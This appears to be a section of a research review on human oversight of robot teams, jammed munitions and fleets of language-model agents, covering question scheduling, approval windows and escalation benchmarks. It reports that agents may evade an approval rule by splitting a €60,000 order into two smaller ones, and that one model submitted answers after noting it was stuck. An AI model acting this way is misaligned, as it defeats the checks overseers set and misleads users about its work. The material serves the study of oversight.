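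The robots form a ring, and each meets its two neighbors in turn. At a meeting, two robots merge their maps, pass on requests, and agree on the time and place of their next meeting. From time to time, one of them goes to the operator with everything it has collected. The operator sets a limit, T, on how old his information about any robot may become. If χ is the date of the oldest information already certain to reach him, the next meeting must satisfy

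meeting time + travel time from there to the operator ≤ χ + T.

Suppose the limit is 120 seconds and χ is second 60. A robot must then bring the operator newer information by second 180. If the meeting place is 40 seconds from the operator, the two robots must meet by second 140, and they drop tasks from their routes until they can make that deadline.

Tian and colleagues prove that this rule keeps the operator's information within the limit if the robots estimate travel times correctly. The limit applies only to messages going to the operator, so a robot can work out the latest time its request will arrive but not the latest time the answer will come back.

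When robots need the operator to confirm or correct something, one of them carries the question to him. They need a live link when a robot asks for direct help, or when the operator asks to see through a robot's camera or steer it. To create this link, several robots form a chain between the operator and that robot, each within radio range of the next. A robot that joins the chain first tells one of its neighbors in the ring that it is leaving, then meets the other as scheduled to pass on the new plan. The remaining robots close the ring and continue exploring.

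In a simulated office of 90 by 70 meters, two operators and eight robots completed five tasks that needed a chain. Each chain took 16 to 44 seconds to form. Only one of the five requests came from a robot, so the simulation is a better test of operators reaching robots than of robots asking for help.

Tian and colleagues also compared MoRoCo with three earlier methods, which they adapted to report to the operator within 160 seconds. In the largest setting, 120 by 90 meters, four robots explored the whole area with MoRoCo but only about 20 percent of it with each earlier method. Without operator interaction, MoRoCo reached 33 percent. Much of the gain probably came from letting the operator follow the robots into the building, which a drone operator far behind the front can't do.

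In a test in a 100-by-30-meter office, four real ground robots gave their two operators a complete map after about 2,500 seconds. The operators' information was never more than 287 seconds old, within the limit of 300. The operators also used chains to push open a door and pick up a bottle by remote control. The chains took 26 and 27 seconds to form, after about 3 seconds of planning.

When robots plan their meetings, a missed meeting suggests that something has gone wrong, while silence before the agreed time means nothing. In a simulation with ten robots, a robot waited 30 or 60 seconds for a missing neighbor, depending on which neighbor it was, then treated it as failed and arranged for the ring to close without it. Two robots failed during the mission, and the others still finished. However, a robot delayed for two minutes by an obstacle would also be treated as failed.

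The method should still partly work under jamming, because two drones close together are hard to jam. But MoRoCo predicts link quality from distance and walls, and an enemy can switch on or move a jammer after the drones have agreed where to meet. A fixed-wing drone also can't stop at a meeting place, so it has to circle there and use fuel.

### A team split by jamming

Some orders are safe only if every robot receives them. In MoRoCo, robots that have left the ring to form a chain may not learn that the operator has moved, so the system postpones the move until the whole team is back together. Postponing works for a change that can wait, but not for an order to stop attacking.

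Suppose an operator permits 20 munitions to strike up to six missile launchers in a valley before noon. At 10:00, jamming cuts off contact with ten of the munitions. At 10:03, the operator learns that refugees have entered the valley and withdraws permission. The ten munitions still in contact stop, but the other ten may still attack until noon because their last order allows it.

A permission that expires quickly reduces this danger. If each one lasts five minutes and the operator renews it every minute, the far half must stop by 10:05. But jamming that lasts more than five minutes also prevents strikes he would have wanted. A longer permission would let the far half keep striking through more of the jamming, but it would also extend the time during which the operator cannot stop those drones.

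The two halves could also use the same permission twice. If the operator permitted six strikes and each half counts only its own, together they might carry out twelve. The team can prevent this with six tokens, one per permitted strike. Only one copy of each token exists, so the total can't exceed six, however the team splits. But if five tokens are in the half that finds no launchers, the other half can strike only once. It must not replace the missing tokens, even if it thinks they are lost.

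A second operator may be able to reach the far half, but he must wait until the first operator's permission has expired there before taking over. Otherwise, the munitions could be acting on orders from both. Under the five-minute rule, he would wait until 10:05, plus a margin for differences between the munitions' clocks.

While the team is split, one operator may approve a target that the other has refused. When the halves reconnect, they can't settle the conflict by following the later order, because its sender may not have known what the other operator had seen. It is safer to let the refusal stand until the operators have talked, though a munition may already have struck.

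## Fleets of language-model agents that share one human

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to work through a task in steps, with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Many software developers now run several agents at once, and any of them may pause for the user to answer a question or approve an action. Jamming and terrain rarely cut these agents off from their user, as they can with drones, but a user who is busy with another agent can be just as hard to reach.

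*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives an example from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One agent is building a daily sales report and asks which time zone defines a business day. Another is building an online checkout and asks whether customers may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both agents have stopped and are waiting for the same person to answer.

Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 people at Microsoft Research who regularly ran several agent sessions at once, most often three. The fan-out formula would give three if an agent worked alone for ten minutes and then needed five minutes of attention, but the study measured neither time. Participants most consistently missed errors and requests for clarification, even though the requests needed an immediate answer. Someone absorbed in one session would return to another and find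 it stuck at a question.

Long and colleagues then built a tool that helps a developer divide up work, logs each session, and shows all sessions on one screen. A session that needs an answer turns yellow and blinks. Sixteen developers did short coding tasks with and without the tool. With it, they finished tasks at a 63 percent higher rate and supervised about one more agent at the busiest moment. They did not feel significantly more in control, or more successful at redirecting an agent. The experiment tested the whole tool at once, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the blinking signal.

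### Search, work or ask

Wang and colleagues model a purchasing manager whose agents each handle one purchase. Each agent lacks one piece of information, such as the longest acceptable delivery time, which may be in the records of earlier orders. In each short period, an agent can either search the records or do work that doesn't depend on the missing information, such as comparing prices. It can also send the manager a question, which takes none of the agent's time. The manager is available only in some periods and answers at most one question in each. While its question waits, the agent can keep working or searching. If it finds the answer itself, it withdraws the question.

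The model adds up four costs: a wait cost for each period a task is unfinished, and a cost for each search, each question that interrupts the manager, and each answer. Unlike agents using the transfer-of-control strategies in Electric Elves, its agents can never act on a guess, so their only alternative to asking is searching.

Searching becomes less promising with each failure, because it looks more and more likely that the records don't contain the answer. If p is the initial probability that they do, and α is the chance that one search finds an answer that is there, the next search after k failures succeeds with probability

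q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k).

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, this falls from 30 percent for the first search to 4 percent after four failures and 2 percent after five. An agent that has already asked and has no other work should search again, in any period when the manager is away, as long as

q(k) × (cost of an answer + wait cost per period / a) > cost of a search,

where a is the probability that the manager is available in a given period. A successful search saves the manager an answer and saves the task an average wait of 1/a periods. If an answer and a period of waiting cost 1 point each, a search costs 0.1 and the manager is available half the time, the agent should stop searching after five failures.

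When the agent should first ask also depends on the penalty for an interruption. With the same numbers, it should ask immediately if the penalty is 1.5 points or less, but only after three failed searches if the penalty is 8 points.

### Why other work can be a reason to ask sooner

Wang and colleagues prove that an agent sometimes should not put off its question, even when it has other work. Suppose that the penalty is 1 point for each period of waiting, interruption or answer and 0.1 points for each search, and that the manager is available half the time. The records have a 50 percent chance of containing the answer, and a single search shows whether they do.

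| Expected cost in points | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

(The paper gives the costs in the second row, and those in the first follow from its model.)

If the agent has no other work, it should search first, since there is an even chance that it won't need the manager at all. If it has one period of other work, it should ask first, because the manager, if available, will answer while the agent works, whereas a search would delay that work. If the manager is away, the agent searches and withdraws the question if it finds the answer.

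If the agent asks first, the chance that the manager has to answer rises from 50 to 75 percent. The agent saves only 0.05 points, about 1 percent, so the advantage could easily disappear once other agents need the same manager.

Asking early is worthwhile here because the agent can withdraw its question. If it had to stop searching once it asked, asking first would cost 4 points, and searching would be better. The option to withdraw therefore leads the manager to answer more questions in this example, even though agents can cancel some. When Wang and colleagues allowed repeated searches, withdrawal lowered the best achievable cost in every setting they examined, but it increased the number of answers in 19 to 40 percent of them.

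### Why the order depends on all the questions

Suppose the manager can now answer one question in every period, and three agents have nothing left to do except find their missing information. Agent A loses 4 points for each period it waits, B loses 1 and C loses 0.5. A search has a 75 percent chance of finding A's answer, a 10 percent chance of finding B's and no chance of finding C's. The table shows the expected total loss, depending on which agent the manager answers first.

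| Agents waiting | A first | B first | C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.10 | 6.14 | – |
| A, B and C | 7.65 | 7.36 | 7.86 |

When only A and B are waiting, the manager should answer A, the more urgent one, while B searches. When C is waiting too, he should answer B first, because A will probably find its own answer in the meantime, leaving him free to answer C in the next period. If he answered A first, there would be a 90 percent chance that both B and C still needed him.

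A ranking that scores each agent separately gives A and B the same scores in both cases, so it must rank them wrongly in one case. Index methods, such as the one for choosing which robot to help, have this limitation, although Wang and colleagues found that approximate rankings can still be useful.

### The pairwise coordination policy

As with robots, nobody can compute the best joint plan for a large fleet. Wang and colleagues' pairwise coordination policy solves the problem only for each agent alone and for each pair. For every pair, it calculates the extra loss when the two agents share the manager rather than each having its own. Suppose the manager is available half the time and two agents can only wait for him, one losing 4 points per period and the other losing 1. He should answer the agent losing 4 points first. The other then waits two extra periods on average, so the extra loss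 from sharing is 2 points.

The policy estimates future cost by adding the costs of the individual agents and the prices of all the pairs. In each period, it chooses the actions with the lowest total of immediate and estimated future cost. The estimate is exact when at most two agents still lack information. When no search can succeed, the policy's cost is at most twice that of the best possible plan.

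In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks each, the policy cost 0.07 percent more than the optimum on average and 1.87 percent more in the worst case. It cost 18 percent less than a rule that never searched and asked about the most urgent task first, 31 percent less than asking in random order, and 29 percent less than a rule that searched once before asking.

Those rules are weak, and most of the savings don't come from coordination. Another policy in the test, the solo policy, decided whether each agent should search or ask as if that agent had the manager to itself. The pairwise policy cost only 1.1 percent less than the solo policy on average. In further simulations, its advantage grew from 2.3 percent with four tasks to 12.1 percent with 48. It achieved this by searching more and asking less, because a successful search also leaves the manager free for other agents.

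The policy also needs values for how often searches succeed and how often the manager is available. When Wang and colleagues gave it wrong values, its average cost stayed within 0.74 percent of the optimum, but in the worst case its cost was over 10 percent above the optimum.

In a case study, the language model gpt-6.1-sol did the purchasing work through Codex. Each agent separated current quotes from outdated ones, calculated what each supplier would cost, and chose the cheapest one that could deliver in time. A search gave the agent six documents, which included the required delivery time only if the search succeeded. A script played the manager. Each row of the table gives average costs over ten sets of four tasks.

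| Manager available | Cost of a search | Pairwise policy | Solo policy | Always ask | Search once, then ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| Always | 1.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 25.3 |
| A quarter of the time | 0.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
| A quarter of the time | 1.5 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

The pairwise policy had the lowest cost in each row, though it tied with two others in the second. Its clearest lead over the solo policy was in the last row, where it lowered the cost by an average of 11.2 percent per set. The reduction varied widely between the ten sets, but the average is close to the model's prediction of 9.4 percent.

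The agents chose the right supplier all 640 times, recognized all 91 sets of documents that contained the delivery time, and rejected all 276 that didn't. The case study therefore shows that the policy can direct real language-model agents on tasks that are easy for them. It doesn't test whether an agent can tell when to ask, because the policy decided that.

### When nobody approves in time

A question about delivery times can wait for an answer, but the situation may change before someone answers a request to approve an action. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), named for state, action space, reward and constraints, describes software that checks an agent's actions before, during and after it takes them. Some of the software's rules block an action, and others refer it to a person. Each rule that refers an action to a person must set a reversibility window, which is how long someone could still undo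 the action without mounting costs.

In Besanson's example, an agent needs a person's approval for any purchase order of €50,000 or more. If the person approves, the order goes ahead. If they change it, the software checks the new version. If they refuse, the agent looks for another plan. If nobody answers within ten minutes, the software denies the order and ends the run.

Whether people can answer in time depends on the queue. For several people who share one queue, Besanson gives the standard formula

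mean wait = P / (cμ − λ),

where c is the number of people, μ is the number of requests each can answer per hour, λ is the number that arrive per hour, and P is the chance that a new request finds everyone busy. Suppose an approval takes 4 minutes on average and 12 orders an hour need one. With one approver, the mean wait is 16 minutes, which is longer than the window. With two, it is 46 seconds. A company therefore can't decide which actions need approval without also deciding how many people will be there to approve them.

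Besanson compares the window with the mean wait, but many answers can be late even when the mean is acceptable. If only 9 orders arrive an hour, the mean wait for a single approver is 6 minutes, but 37 percent of answers would come after the ten-minute limit (somewhat fewer if expired requests leave the queue).

SARC requires a denial when no person can answer within the time window. This is management by consent with an expiry time. Doing nothing isn't always safe, as with a drone that is about to run out of battery. If an agent needs approval to renew a website's security certificate, a denial could take the site offline.

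An agent may also respond to a denial by trying something else. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, reports that agents look for alternative paths by design. An agent that can't place an order for €60,000 might place two for €30,000, and neither would trigger the rule in Besanson's example.

Besanson tested SARC on a simulated purchasing task. With exact checks, the agent never broke a hard rule, which the design nearly guarantees. The test had no human approvers, and Besanson doesn't present the result as an estimate of how SARC would perform in a real company.

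### How well models judge when to escalate

Escalation means handing a decision to a person or to a more capable agent. The pairwise policy and SARC both use separate software to decide when an agent escalates to a person. In many coding agents, the language model itself has to decide when to use a tool for asking the user.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this judgment on 300 coding and database tasks in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. They created three to five gaps in each task by removing information or making it ambiguous or contradictory. One task asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without saying what counted as quick. The agent could ask a simulated person questions, but the person supplied the missing information only if the question addressed a specific gap. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

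| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, must ask | Coding tasks, full information | Coding tasks, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86 | 5 | 67 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86 | 17 | 67 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89 | 35 | 85 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91 | 39 | 69 | 9 |

GPT-5.3-Codex rarely asked questions and resolved only 14 percent of the gaps in the database tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61 percent of them, but it sometimes noted in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway. Gemini 3.1 Pro found almost as many of these gaps as Claude but asked more irrelevant questions.

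The test is strict because a single unresolved gap fails the task. An agent with an independent 61 percent chance of resolving each gap would resolve all four gaps in a task only 14 percent of the time. The simulated person was also less helpful than a colleague, who might understand a vague question and volunteer the missing information. All four models date from early 2026, so newer ones may do better.

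Asking all the questions at the start would spare the user later interruptions, but it would miss most of the gaps. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 11 percent of them when it had only the written task and couldn't explore the database, compared with 61 percent when it could.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, looked at when models escalate if they know how accurate they are likely to be. Eight models predicted recorded outcomes, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, with the help of a statistic that came with its accuracy. Each model then either acted on its prediction or escalated. If acting on a wrong prediction costs R times as much as escalating, the agent should escalate when its chance of being right is below

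1 − 1/R.

For R = 4, the limit is 75 percent. An agent that is right 70 percent of the time but believes it is right 80 percent of the time will act instead of escalating, and lose an average of 1.2 points instead of 1.

The accuracy at which a model escalated half the time ranged from 53 percent to over 100 percent. A value over 100 means that, on the fitted trend, the model escalated most decisions however accurate it was. Neither size nor model family predicted the value. For example, it was 91 percent for GPT-5-nano and 53 percent for GPT-5-mini. These values aren't errors in themselves, because the prompts did not give the costs. But a user who switches models may suddenly get far more or far fewer requests.

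DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy without the statistic. The estimate was too high in 66 percent of the combinations of model and situation.

### Training a model to ask

With R = 4, the small model Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly between acting and escalating 62 percent of the time. Neither telling it the costs nor letting it reason at length helped much alone, but doing both raised the figure to 79 percent. GPT-5-mini improved from 65 to 87 percent with both.

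DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then trained the Qwen model on worked examples of reading off its accuracy and comparing the expected costs. Afterward it made almost no mistakes, even on a type of prediction that was not in the training data. But when it was not given the accuracy figure, it was right only about 84 percent of the time, because the training had not taught it to estimate its own accuracy. It made up a figure, usually between 75 and 85 percent, and then did the arithmetic correctly.

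Trinh and colleagues trained a larger Qwen model by rewarding questions that addressed a gap and penalizing those that didn't. After training, the model found more gaps, asked fewer irrelevant questions and solved more tasks. Training on either database or coding tasks also improved its questions on the other, which suggests that it learned more than a list of typical gaps. But each test had only 30 tasks and used the same kind of simulated person.

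An agent can also escalate to a stronger model. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) proves that the avoidable loss from doing so depends on how accurately the agent estimates its own chance of success, and argues that confident mistakes do the most harm. The evidence is mostly theory and simulation, with one small test on coding models. Escalation could spare the person some questions, but not those about an unstated preference or a permission that only the person can give.

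### Approving without looking

Users of software agents often approve actions without checking them closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Code review can miss harmful actions, because a command can delete files or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code. Developers who knew of security incidents or concerning practices approved actions without close review more often than others, perhaps because heavier users hear of more incidents and face more approval requests. The answers are self-reported, and the sample does not represent developers in general.

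*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports about agents and their users' files. The user's review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the user couldn't tell from the prompt what would happen. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. The reports can't show how often a user's review prevented harm, because people seldom report a problem that didn't occur.

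*Let the Agent Do It?* warns designers not to read repeated approvals as growing trust, because they may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to finish. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) found that too many approval requests can reduce safety, in a simulation that assumed reviewers tire. Anthropic's Claude Code has an automatic mode, meant partly to reduce this fatigue, in which the software settles more of the approvals itself.

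### Which lessons carry over from robots

Some of the lessons from drones and robots have been tested on language-model agents, while others are so far only analogies.

| Lesson from drones and robots | Evidence with language-model agents |
|---|---|
| Each request can delay the others | Interviews with developers, simulations, and the purchasing study with its scripted manager |
| Keep working while a request waits, and withdraw it if the problem is solved | Simulations and the purchasing study |
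| People may approve without checking | A survey and user reports |
| Set in advance what happens if nobody answers | A proposed design, but no test with human approvers |
| Recommend one request and keep the rest visible | Analogy: nobody has repeated the alarm experiments with agents |

Withdrawing questions may also work less well with real people than in the model, where it carries no penalty. Someone who has already spent three minutes on a question loses that time when the question is withdrawn.

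Time-outs matter less for many agents than for drones, because an agent can usually pause without using fuel or losing its work. By default, it can wait indefinitely for the answer to an ordinary question, while a drone that did so would crash. Waiting indefinitely doesn't work for tasks with a deadline, or for actions that would leave something half done if paused, such as moving a customer database to a new server. An agent should settle its questions about these before it starts.

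An agent can also explain its problem in words. The commanders in the munition simulation lacked context when 40 drones had refused a role, whereas an agent can describe what it has tried and suggest an answer. The user can reply with a general instruction, such as which time zone to use in all reports, so that the same question doesn't come up again. But the user has to read the explanation, and it may omit the most important fact.

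The agent's stated confidence is harder to use. A designer can check the confidence of a drone's target classifier against thousands of labeled pictures, but a general-purpose agent may face a different task every time. As with the drones' target labels, sending only low-confidence decisions to a person would miss confident mistakes. It seems safer to also route requests by possible harm, as the €50,000 limit does, because the size of an order doesn't depend on how sure the agent is.
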